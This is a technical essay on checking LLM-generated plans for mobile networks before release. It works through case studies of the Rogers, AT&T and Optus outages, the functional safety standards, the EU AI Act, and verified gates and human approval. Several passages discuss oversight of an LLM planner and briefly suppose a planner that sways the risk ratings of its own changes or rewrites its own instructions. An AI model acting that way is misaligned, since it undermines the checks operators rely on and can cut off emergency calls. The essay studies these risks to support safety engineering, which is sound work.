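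## Does a passed check show that the network is safe?

A passed check is evidence about one plan, one list of properties and one model of the network. An operator that moves from "the plan passed" to "the plan is safe to carry out" relies on further premises, whether or not anyone has written them down:

1. The properties cover the hazards, so a plan that satisfies all of them puts nobody in danger.
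2. The model contains every mechanism through which the plan could violate a property.
3. The network state that the checker received is true and up to date.
4. The network carries out exactly what the checker approved.
5. The checker works correctly and does not share the planner's mistakes.
6. If one of these premises is false, the operator notices and restores service before anyone comes to harm.

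If premises 1 to 5 are all true, a plan that passes the check does no harm. Premise 6 matters when one of them is false. If each of the first five has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. Searching the model more thoroughly hardly changes that figure, because the search is only part of premise 5. The conclusion covers only the plan, and equipment can still fail when nobody is changing anything.

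### Objections and replies

People write the lists of hazards, and they leave things out. For example, the emergency-call property derived earlier required a cell on the air with free resource blocks, but assumed that the cell was connected to the core network. One remedy is to state the property in terms of the whole service. ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, says carriers must ensure at all times that emergency calls reach the emergency call service. A property worded this way covers causes of failure that nobody foresaw, but a checker can evaluate it only if the checker's model extends from the phone to the call centre.

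No model of a network is complete, but it needs to include only the mechanisms that affect the property being checked. Engineers can look for missing mechanisms by recreating the conditions of a past outage in the model and submitting the change that caused it to the checker. If the checker approves the change, the model lacks the mechanism behind the outage. This test covers only failures that have already happened, so it works better if operators share the details of their outages.

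A check of the network's state can be out of date within seconds if another plan, a fault or a crowd changes the network. VeraRAN solves much of this problem by rechecking after such changes, but rechecking doesn't help if a record was wrong from the start. For example, an equipment register dated today may still misstate which services depend on a firewall. Software should read the state from the equipment where it can, and the operator needs a second source for facts that the equipment cannot report.

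After the checker approves a plan, an adapter may round a value or send a command twice, and a base station may report success without acting. To guard against altered commands, software can compute a hash at approval (a short code that changes if the commands change), refuse to send any list with a different hash, and read the settings back afterwards. Pauses are harder to guard against. A plan that is safe if it takes 20 minutes can be dangerous if technicians stop halfway and return the next night, even though the checker approved every command they sent.

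The checker is a program and may have bugs. Engineers can reduce this risk by using a complicated program to search for a proof and a much smaller program to confirm it. But even a bug-free checker will not detect a misreading that affects both the plan and the formula it is checked against, as can happen when one LLM writes both. An operator can look for these mistakes by planting faults in plans, especially faults that the planner tends to make, and counting how many pass.

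A bad plan can be hard to undo even though most network settings are reversible. Someone has to notice the harm, identify the change that caused it and reach the equipment, and a bad plan can prevent all three. Automatic rollback helps when nobody can reach the equipment, because the equipment returns to its old configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a set time. It does not help if the engineer confirms a harmful change because the measurements look normal.

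The outages at Rogers, AT&T Mobility and Optus show how these premises fail in practice. None of the sources attributes the network changes behind these outages to an LLM's plan. The outages are evidence about how such changes get past checks, but not about how often LLM planners make mistakes.

### Rogers, July 2022

In the early morning of 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest operators, lost its mobile and fixed networks for about a day, leaving more than 12 million customers without service. The Canadian regulator commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which traces the outage to the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade.

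The distribution routers linked the access networks to the core. While tidying their configuration, staff deleted a filter that had limited the routing information these routers passed on. Without it, the distribution routers flooded the core routers with Internet routing data. The core routers ran out of memory and processing capacity and crashed within minutes.

Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating because of earlier successes, and by the sixth phase it was low. A low rating meant the change needed no extra scrutiny, higher approval or laboratory test. Five clean phases are weak evidence even by the rule for clean runs, which would still allow a failure rate of up to 45% per phase and applies only to repeats of the same change.

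The radio network stayed on the air even though the core network had failed, so customers' phones did not automatically switch to other operators' networks for emergency calls. A large proportion of customers could not reach 911. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks while the core was briefly up, and some newer phones did switch to another operator on their own.

The emergency-call formula G(m → e) could have remained true throughout this outage, because e does not depend on the core network. A runtime fallback that kept as many cells as possible switched on might even have prolonged the harm, because more phones might have looked for another network if the cells that lost the core had stopped transmitting.

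The clearest failure was in the model, because the risk algorithm considered earlier successes but not what the filter did. A formal check of the configuration could have caught the filter's deletion if its rules described which routes each router passes on and how many the core routers can hold. It would have found that, without the filter, the core routers would receive more routes than they could hold. A check limited to the radio network would have missed the problem.

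A laboratory test would probably have caught it too, if the test network had carried as much routing data as the real one. Xona Partners recommend that laboratory equipment and scenarios accurately reflect the live network. They also conclude that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the outage, and Rogers added such protection afterwards. This kind of runtime limit is simple because a router only has to count the routes it receives, without identifying why there are too many.

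Recovery was slow because engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the failed core, and staff phoned one another on Rogers' own network. The company had to send people to remote sites and supply SIM cards from other operators. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to reverse, and its engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

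### AT&T Mobility, February 2024

AT&T Mobility's outage of 22 February 2024 began when the company made a network change with an equipment configuration error, according to *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, the Benton Institute's summary of an investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). As a protective response, the network disconnected every device, which spread the effects of the error across the country. The outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked 92 million voice calls and caused 25,000 calls to 911 to fail, according to FCC figures reported by DatacenterDynamics.

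The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network that AT&T runs for police, fire and ambulance services. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet* quotes the FCC's finding that 4G voice and all 5G services were affected from 2:45 to 5:00 a.m. AT&T restored FirstNet first but did not notify its users until three hours after the outage began, nearly an hour after their service had returned. Restoring all other customers took at least 12 hours, possibly in part because many phones tried to reconnect at once. Xona Partners call this a signalling storm and describe how Rogers avoided one by readmitting its phones gradually.

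The FCC criticized AT&T for not thoroughly testing, reviewing and approving the change before making it, according to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*. This most clearly violated the premise that the network carries out only what a checker has approved. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC judged that the outage could probably have been prevented or mitigated.

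Forma​lly checking the intended design would not have been enough if the equipment's settings differed from it. Comparing settings read from the equipment with an approved design might have found the error. A runtime gate could have refused to connect equipment without a matching approval. AT&T introduced new technical controls within two days, and Digital Trends reports that it also scanned its network for elements that lacked them.

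A simulation could have predicted the scale of the outage only if it reproduced the protective response. Engineers may leave such responses out because they seldom occur in normal operation. Three months earlier, a safety preset in Optus's routers had triggered an outage in Australia that also affected emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*. Protective mechanisms can therefore be hazards themselves, so the list of properties to check should cover what happens when one acts on a whole network at once.

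### Optus, September 2025

The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 interrupted ordinary calls only briefly, but most emergency calls in the affected areas failed for almost 14 hours. Optus commissioned Kerry Schott, a former senior public official, to review the outage, and TelSoc's *News and Events* reproduces a detailed account of her findings.

The contractor Nokia had upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls for Optus without trouble, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the review. Six earlier upgrades of the same type had left the call gateway running. This time, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, which meant locking the gateway so that it accepted no new calls. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* quotes the company's statement that engineers should redirect the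 traffic before they apply the lock.

Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include the diversion, and three reviewers did not notice the omission. Nokia also classified the change as having "no impact", and the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low risk. As a result, the change received neither a deeper engineering review nor scrutiny by a senior board.

Once the gateway was locked, phones moved their ordinary calls to other gateways. But each emergency call needed a new registration, and many phones found no working route. Of 605 attempts, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through other operators, and 455 apparently never connected. Optus linked the outage to two deaths, which coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

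An earlier safety measure may have made things worse. Optus had reduced how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call, from 600 seconds to 10, so that one phone model could retry sooner after a failure. Schott's review found that this was the most important technical difference between Optus and other Australian networks, and Optus has since restored the limit to 600 seconds. A property that required only quick retries would have favoured the harmful 10-second setting.

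The mistake has the same form as putting a cell to sleep before the handover has taken effect. If l means that the gateway is locked and d means that emergency calls are still directed to it, the plan should satisfy

G(l → ¬d),

where ¬ means "not". A model checker would find the violation at the first lock command. But if engineers had checked only that calls can connect, and had assumed in their model that emergency calls move to another gateway as ordinary calls do, the plan would have passed. The result depends on whether the model contains that difference.

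A simulator would have had to represent the phones as well as the network. Laboratory tests cited in the review found that Apple and Samsung phones searched for another route in different ways, and that even successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect. Runtime limits would have required less knowledge of how phones behave. The gateway's software could have refused the lock while calls were still directed to the gateway, or removed the lock when emergency calls began to fail.

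Such a monitor would have needed regional figures. Optus measured emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in the affected states. The 605 attempts averaged about 43 an hour, though fewer people would have called at night. With three out of four attempts failing, regional figures would probably have revealed the problem within an hour or two. Instead, engineers dismissed two alarms as side effects of the upgrade, and Optus tested emergency calls only after an ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. Nokia received the instruction to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., and service returned minutes later.

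Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who made the change correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had reviewed, and that Schott's review does not explain why people's decisions made sense to them at the time. The two accounts partly agree, because choosing an outdated procedure was itself a departure from good practice. The objection matters for automated planning because an LLM planner that followed the same approved steps perfectly would have caused the same outage.

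### What coverage can mean

Coverage is the share of a set that a check or test has examined, so a coverage figure is informative only if the set is named. Network plans have at least four such sets.

| Coverage of | What engineers count | Example of full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| States | Conditions the modelled network can be in | The checker visits every state |
| Scenarios | Outside conditions, such as load, faults and types of phone | The simulator runs every scenario on the list |
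| Properties | Hazards that have at least one property | Every listed hazard has a formula |
| Actions | Commands the planner can issue | The tests use every command |

A check can cover every state of a model without covering every safety requirement, as a small invented model based on the Optus outage shows. The model has four states, determined by whether calls are directed to a gateway and whether the gateway is locked. If the only property is that ordinary calls connect, a checker can visit all four states and find no violation, because ordinary calls take another route. State coverage is 100% even though no property covers emergency calls.

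Suppose the operator adds that property and tests the gateway by following the correct procedure: divert the traffic, lock the gateway, unlock it and return the traffic. These tests use all four commands but miss one of the four states, the dangerous one in which the gateway is locked while calls are still directed to it. Repeating the procedure with ten types of phone would also cover all ten scenarios on the operator's list without reaching that state.

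Full property coverage, where every hazard has a formula, can also fail to show that the network is safe. A formula can be vacuously true, or it can hold only because the tests never create the conditions in which it matters.

Engineers therefore need to know which combinations they have tested. Four states, ten types of phone and four commands give 160 combinations, though some of them make no practical difference. Ten tests could include every state, phone type and command but cover only about 6% of the combinations. Formal checking can cover every combination in a small model, but it misses hazards that no checked property describes and commands that the model leaves out.

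### Gaps that layered checks close and gaps they share

Suppose a plan raises cell N's power and then takes cell A off the air for maintenance. A range check tests the values, a formal check tests the order of the steps, a simulator estimates the signal at the farms, and a runtime monitor tracks the load. Each layer uses information or tests a possibility that the others do not, so it can catch problems they miss. For example, if a crowd arrives after the simulation, the monitor can still stop the plan.

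Suppose a contractor turned N's antenna last month and nobody updated the inventory. N passes the range check because it is a valid cell. The formal check uses the inventory, which still lists N as covering the farms. The simulator uses the old antenna direction, and the monitor shows N transmitting with spare capacity. The plan passes all four layers, and the farms lose emergency coverage. The plan would also pass a fifth check that relied on the same inventory.

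A short calculation shows how much such a shared gap matters. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous plans independently, all three miss one dangerous plan in 1,000. Suppose instead that 2% of dangerous plans involve a wrong inventory entry that hides the danger from every layer, and that the layers are independent for the rest. The share that gets through is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.021,

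or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A fourth layer of the same quality reduces it only to about 2.01%. Correcting half of the wrong entries would nearly halve it.

Rogers and Optus shared a weakness: the risk rating given to a change determined which checks it went through. At Rogers, one low rating meant that the change skipped extra scrutiny, higher-level approval and laboratory testing. At Optus, wrong classifications meant that the change skipped two further reviews, and the three reviewers who did see the procedure all missed the same omission. Counting the checks in either company's written process would therefore have overstated its protection.

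This weakness would be more serious if an LLM planner could influence the risk ratings of its own changes. Where only critical changes need human approval, as at Deutsche Telekom, classifying a change is a safety decision. The operator could use fixed rules that rate each change by type of command and equipment, and that do not lower the rating after earlier successes. Those rules would need an accurate record of the equipment that emergency calls depend on.

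Checks can rely on the same clock as well as the same inventory. CNA's *Telstra says external review finds network timing system caused July outage* reports that in July 2026, wrong date information spread through parts of the Australian operator's mobile network after planned maintenance and caused an outage. Certificates, measurements and time-limited proposals all carry dates. If every layer took the time from one faulty source, each could treat an old measurement as current.

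The most direct way to find a shared gap is to measure the service without relying on the records that the checks use. A test emergency call from the affected area, before and after each change, would pass through the real phone, cell, core network and gateway. At Optus, a test call straight after the lock might have revealed the failure before most callers needed help. One successful call would still have been weak evidence that the service worked, because about a quarter of the attempts connected during the failure, and phones of different makes behaved differently.

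Test calls also take up emergency call-takers' time, and Australian rules require companies to minimise calls that are not genuine. Network operators would probably need a dedicated test number whose calls follow the same route as real emergency calls. The Australian Department of Infrastructure describes tests of the whole emergency-call system every six months, starting in November 2025. These tests could expose lasting faults, such as phones that cannot switch networks. Each risky change would still need its own test, because a six-monthly test would be very unlikely to fall within a lock that lasts 14 hours.

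## What safety standards require now and might require of language-model planners

No safety standard in force in late 2026 appears to specify how an operator should check an LLM's plan before releasing it to a mobile network. The checks described so far come from research papers and operators' own procedures. Functional safety standards specify how reliable a safety function must be, and standards committees are now extending them to AI. Telecom bodies and lawmakers have mostly focused on who controls an AI agent and what records it leaves.

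### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general standard for electronic systems that reduce risk. It ties each safety function to a hazardous event, such as a robot arm striking somebody who has opened its guard. Engineers work out how much the function must reduce the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure each time the function has to act |
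|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hourly rates are for functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year, and the last column is for functions that act less often. The upper limit for SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, a rate too low to establish by testing alone.

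Engineers calculate these rates mainly from random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so its errors are systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for preventing systematic failures, and these become stricter as the SIL rises. A planner that puts a cell to sleep too early has made a systematic error, even if its plans vary from run to run. A low error rate on a benchmark would therefore not qualify an LLM for a SIL.

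The software part of the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. It gives the same ratings to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Engineers may still use either technique, but they have to justify it to the assessor. The ratings predate LLMs and cover techniques used inside a safety-related system, so they do not settle whether an LLM may plan changes to a network that such a system uses.

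A mobile network normally has no safety integrity level (SIL) of its own because, under the black channel principle, the devices at each end carry out the safety function. A planner can still increase the danger by making those devices act more often. Suppose a safety device is meant to stop a machine whenever the wireless link drops, but fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If the link drops once a year, the device will fail to stop the machine about once in 1,000 years. If a planner's changes make the link drop once a week, the same device will fail to stop the machine about once in 19 years.

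### Where an LLM planner fits in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It also holds that a system needs the same level of functional safety whether or not it uses AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

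TR 5469 gives one way to classify AI by its role. The network examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the text of TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | An LLM decides when to wake a cell needed for emergency calls |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | An LLM diagnoses faults in the system that wakes the cell |
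| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make automated decisions | An LLM writes the code of a runtime monitor |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot make automated decisions | An LLM writes the code that displays the monitor's alarms |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An LLM's energy plans make safety-related links drop more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An LLM manages only equipment that no safety service depends on |

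A second scale classifies the technology itself. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Class III technology has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. TR 5469 considers deep-learning models more likely to belong to Class II or III. It does not classify LLMs, but a general-purpose LLM is hard to place in Class I because its developers did not build it from a specification of its behaviour.

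If an LLM belongs to Class III, TR 5469 lists no accepted approach for levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. An operator would therefore gain more from separating the planner from safety services than from choosing a better LLM.

Separation is difficult in a radio network. Even if a planner has no access to the cells that carry railway traffic, it may interfere with them by raising a neighbouring cell's power. To claim level D, an operator would have to show that no permitted command can cause such interference, or place a limit between the planner and the network that prevents it.

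Levels A1 to C also assume that the AI learns only during development. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines earlier verification, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. A planner that rewrites its own instructions after each night's results would raise the same problem, even if its LLM stayed the same.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will provide guidance and Part 3 will give examples. BSI says the series is needed because the existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. It also says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

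The ISO/IEC series on functional safety and AI systems was still in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence* gives 10 April 2026 as the close of voting and comments on Part 3, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft on 11 April. A committee draft can still change considerably, so operators cannot yet rely on its wording.

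### Rail, aviation and road

Standards for individual industries mostly cover the vehicle or the signalling system, not the public network. For rail, the European body CENELEC published EN 50716 in 2023 to replace EN 50128 and EN 50657. It sets requirements for developing railway software. Where a railway treats the network as a black channel, EN 50716 applies to the software in the train and trackside safety devices, not to a public operator's planner.

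Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems to later guidance. It could help the maker of an AI system on board a drone, but the operator of the mobile network that carries the drone's commands is not building an aircraft system.

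For cars, the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers the evidence needed to argue that the whole system is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* shows that a revision of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, was a working draft on 3 March 2026. Its scope is electronic systems installed in mass-produced vehicles. A remote-driving company would therefore have to make the vehicle safe when its link fails, but ISO 26262 would not cover how the network operator should prevent that failure.

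### Telecom standards and proof of what an agent did

The O-RAN specifications reserve a function for handling conflicts between xApps but do not prescribe how it should decide. *xTRUCE* lists four things the specifications leave open: which limits the function may never relax, how it should prioritize targets that cannot all be met, what it should send if it runs out of time, and what it should report back. Two controllers could therefore follow the specifications and still treat an ambulance's video link differently when a cell is full.

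3GPP, the body that writes the main mobile standards, covers the management of network digital twins in TS 28.561, part of its Release 19. The European standards body ETSI published a report on network digital twins, GR ZSM 015, in February 2024 and a specification, GS ZSM 018, in December 2024. These documents concern how management software uses a twin and are not functional safety standards. An operator could follow them and still have no agreed figure for how accurate a twin must be before its results can be used to approve a plan for release.

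TM Forum (2026) surveyed decision-makers at 130 operators and reported that 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% said they could produce evidence for it. The survey did not measure how often the AI fails. In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions, according to *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026).

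TM Forum's technical work could support both aims. TM Forum (2026) extends its software architecture to control agents' access centrally and to use AI alongside deterministic systems rather than in place of them. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy* describes a demonstration project that aims for verifiable, controlled and auditable actions. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports plans for a certificate in AI governance.

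According to TelecomTV, the underlying question is how much autonomy operators can give an agent if they cannot prove what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Such proof would help after an accident, but it would not show beforehand that the limits were safe. An agent that stays within badly chosen limits can leave a village unable to make emergency calls, even if its records are complete.

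The same caution applies to autonomy ratings. In February 2026, TM Forum gave Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, a score of 4.0 for some of its energy-saving automation, which forecasts each cell's traffic, changes the cell's configuration, and reverses the change if KPIs fall. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues, who work for Rakuten Mobile, point out in *6G* (2026) that the validation covers the assessment method and the supporting evidence, not the network's actual performance. It also doesn't cover the decisions of LLM agents. TM Forum's public register lists the assessed scenario as partial and the evaluation tool as an alpha version. "Validated Level 4" therefore describes how much of a task runs without people and gives little information about its safety.

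Operators have asked for common rules. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) calls on standards bodies, vendors and operators to agree on trust mechanisms suitable for telecoms and to close gaps in the standards. InfoCom reported that a China Mobile expert on NGMN's board asked for shared test environments and evidence-based validation of agents' behaviour. Laurent Leboucher, who chairs the board, said operators would have to take controlled risks as they learn. This is reasonable for a service such as video streaming, but for emergency calls an operator would need to control the risk by testing where a failure cannot cut off a real caller.

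### The EU AI Act and guidance for industrial systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure. The Act uses another EU law's definition of that infrastructure, which includes providers of public communications networks. Whether an LLM planner for a public network is high-risk therefore depends mainly on whether it is a safety component.

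The 2024 text leaves unclear whether an energy-saving planner is a safety component. Its definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which seems to cover a planner that can switch off a village's only cell. But an introductory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, such as fire-alarm controls in data centres. A planner that only saves energy protects neither, so its maker could argue that it is not high-risk. That argument would be weaker if the operator also used the planner to keep emergency coverage during maintenance.

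The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. For AI in critical infrastructure, the 2024 text lets the maker carry out the conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. An operator that wanted an outside check of its planner would have to arrange one itself.

In June 2026, TM Forum still gave August 2026 as the start of these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including critical digital infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU product-safety laws, such as lifts.

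In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, for example in factories and power stations. The guidance states that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems. It is not legally binding and does not specifically address mobile networks. A factory owner could cite it when refusing to let an LLM decide when a machine must stop, but it does not settle whether an LLM may propose radio settings for the factory if other software makes the safety decision.

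### Keeping LLMs out of safety functions

The agencies have a strong argument for excluding LLMs. Nobody can yet state an LLM's rate of dangerous failures with the confidence that a SIL requires, and for Class III technology nobody knows a method that could replace that figure. Excluding LLMs also sacrifices little where the safety function is simple. A timer can wake a cell at 6 a.m., for example, and is much easier to verify than an LLM.

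The main difficulty in excluding LLMs from a safety function is deciding where that function ends. An operator might keep LLMs away from its emergency-call gateway but let one manage energy use in the cells through which callers reach it. To exclude LLMs consistently, the operator would also have to enforce limits that stop the energy planner from removing emergency coverage.

Excluding LLM planners could also prolong outages. Gajjar and Shah argue that conventional AI models, each trained for a narrow task, become unreliable in unfamiliar situations and cannot read manuals or fault logs. An LLM might connect a loss of data in one part of the network with a routing error in another. Engineers at Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of their outage, and many emergency calls failed in the meantime. If trials on recreated outages showed that teams using LLM planners restored emergency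 calls much sooner without creating new dangers, supporters of exclusion would have to weigh the time saved against the risk of a bad plan. Gajjar and Shah's position paper does not provide this evidence.

### Letting LLMs propose plans behind a verified gate

A gate is software without an LLM that releases a plan only if the plan passes the required checks. Its main advantage is that the operator can use the LLM's good plans and can replace the LLM without repeating any proof about released plans. TR 5469 explicitly covers this arrangement, as the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls.

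The gate then takes on the safety burden, and a rough calculation shows how heavy it can be. Let r be the number of plans per hour, d the share of them that are dangerous, and m the share of dangerous plans that the gate misses. Dangerous plans then reach the network at a rate of

r × d × m.

Suppose an LLM writes one plan a night, 5% of its plans are dangerous, and the operator wants to stay below the upper limit for SIL 3, which is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If every dangerous plan that gets through counts as a dangerous failure, the gate may miss only about one in 21,000 dangerous plans. To show this with 95% confidence by testing, engineers would have to submit about 62,500 different dangerous plans and see the gate reject every one. With 1,000 plans a night, the gate could miss only one in 21 million.

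A formal proof can replace most of these tests, but only for errors that the formal model covers. If a wrong inventory entry hides the danger in 2% of dangerous plans, the gate misses at least that 2%, which is about 400 times the share allowed in the one-plan example. A better LLM helps, because halving d doubles the share of dangerous plans that the gate is allowed to miss. Limiting the damage a plan can do also helps, for instance by permanently withholding the command that switches off a village's last cell.

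Gates can also be too strict. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may restrict an AI component so much that it merely imitates the limiter and gives the operator no benefit. Supporters of a gate should therefore publish how many safe plans it refuses as well as how many dangerous ones it passes. If the gate missed dangerous plans in tests with wrong records or commands that bypass it, that would count heavily against their position. A long series of such tests without a miss would be much better evidence than a record of ordinary nights, when few plans are dangerous.

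### Relying on human approval

Human approval brings in local knowledge and a responsible person, fits into operators' existing procedures, and needs no formal model. It also suits rare changes for which engineers may not have written any properties. Soldani and colleagues describe how Rakuten Mobile uses LLM recommendations for computing resources under human approval, and they propose stricter validation for riskier actions. Their complete design is a proposal, and they do not report its safety.

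Reviewers who approve plans can miss things, as the three at Optus did, and a heavy workload makes this worse. If a planner submits 200 changes a night and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the work takes nearly seven hours. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless plans may also stop expecting a dangerous one. Requiring approval only for the more important changes would help, provided that the operator's method of choosing them is sound.

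Operators could measure how often reviewers miss dangerous plans by mixing such plans into their normal work, with software that blocks the plans even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers caught all of 59 such plans, the operator could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. This would be respectable for a second check but far from enough for SIL 3. If reviewers missed a third of the plans, or did much worse late at night, operators could not justify relying on approval as the main safeguard. Records of ordinary approvals cannot be used to calculate the miss rate, because they do not count the dangerous plans that reviewers failed to recognise.

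The three positions can apply to different parts of one network. An operator could keep LLMs out of the gate and the emergency-call gateway, send ordinary plans through the gate, and require approval for changes that the gate's model does not cover. Supporters of exclusion would still object if a single wrong verdict could allow a plan to remove emergency coverage.

### From an assurance case to a list of evidence

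An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "no released maintenance plan removes emergency coverage from the farms". Engineers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the simulator's error at the farms is below 4 decibels, and attach evidence to each. They also have to explain why the evidence is sufficient. A test report showing an error of 4 decibels supports the main claim only if the gate also requires a margin of at least 4 decibels.

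Writing the safety argument down makes it easier to challenge, because a reviewer can ask what would make each claim false and when its evidence stops being valid. A weak argument can still look convincing if its writers collect only supporting evidence, so somebody outside the project should look for counterexamples.

The following table lists evidence that a future standard could require for such a case. The third column shows what existing texts contain, and the last contains proposals.

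| Evidence | Gap it addresses | Exists in a text | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared properties and assumptions | A plan passes because nobody wrote down the hazard | IEC 61508 requires hazard analysis and written safety requirements | Attach machine-readable properties and assumptions to every verdict |
| Validity range of the twin | The twin judges conditions in which nobody has measured its accuracy | TR 5469 describes how to validate a simulator (guidance only) | State the error for each KPI, place and period, and give no verdict outside them |
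| Sample sizes | A few clean runs pass as proof that failures are rare | TR 5469 bases test size on the target failure rate and confidence (guidance only) | Report every rejected attempt and allow for runs that are not independent |
| Independent checker | The planner and the checker share a mistake | IEC 61508 requires independent assessors; TR 5469 discusses independent monitors | List every model, record and clock that both depend on |
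| Fail-closed release | A plan goes ahead although evidence is missing | TR 5469 describes safe back-up actions (guidance only) | Define a safe default for every type of command |
| Re-checking after a model update | Old tests describe a planner that has since changed | The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system | Repeat tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or data format |
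| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct why a harmful plan went ahead | The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems | Link the exact commands to the verdict, and store the record where the planner cannot alter it |

A declared validity range would let ordinary code identify plans that the twin cannot assess. Suppose engineers have measured cell N's signal at the farms from June to September, with up to 6 decibels of extra power. If a plan raises the power by 9 decibels, or runs in January, the gate should report "no verdict" instead of accepting the twin's estimate. TR 5469 covers whether a simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, implements its own mathematics correctly and matches reality. A twin could meet the first three criteria and still predict the wrong signal at the farms, so the range has to come from real measurements.

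TR 5469 suggests including low-probability, high-impact events in tests in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of failed tests no longer estimates the failure rate in normal operation. Engineers have to correct for the changed frequencies before they compare the result with a target failure rate. A standard should require engineers to report both the number of tests and how they chose the tests.

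Fail-closed release is difficult because withholding a wake command may leave people without service, whereas withholding a sleep command only wastes energy. The default for a wake command might therefore be to carry it out at a power level the operator has already tested. A standard would also have to define what happens if the gate stops working halfway through a plan.

After an LLM update, measurements of the planner, such as the share of dangerous plans d in the calculation above, are no longer valid, but a proof about the gate still holds if the gate and its model have not changed. A change in how the planner receives data can matter as much as a new LLM. Gajjar and Shah tested an LLM agent on checking mobile-network logs and changed only the way it received them. The agent got every case wrong when they put all the logs into the input at once, but its predictions were accurate when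 software first selected and structured the relevant data. An operator that re-tested only after a change of LLM would miss such a failure.

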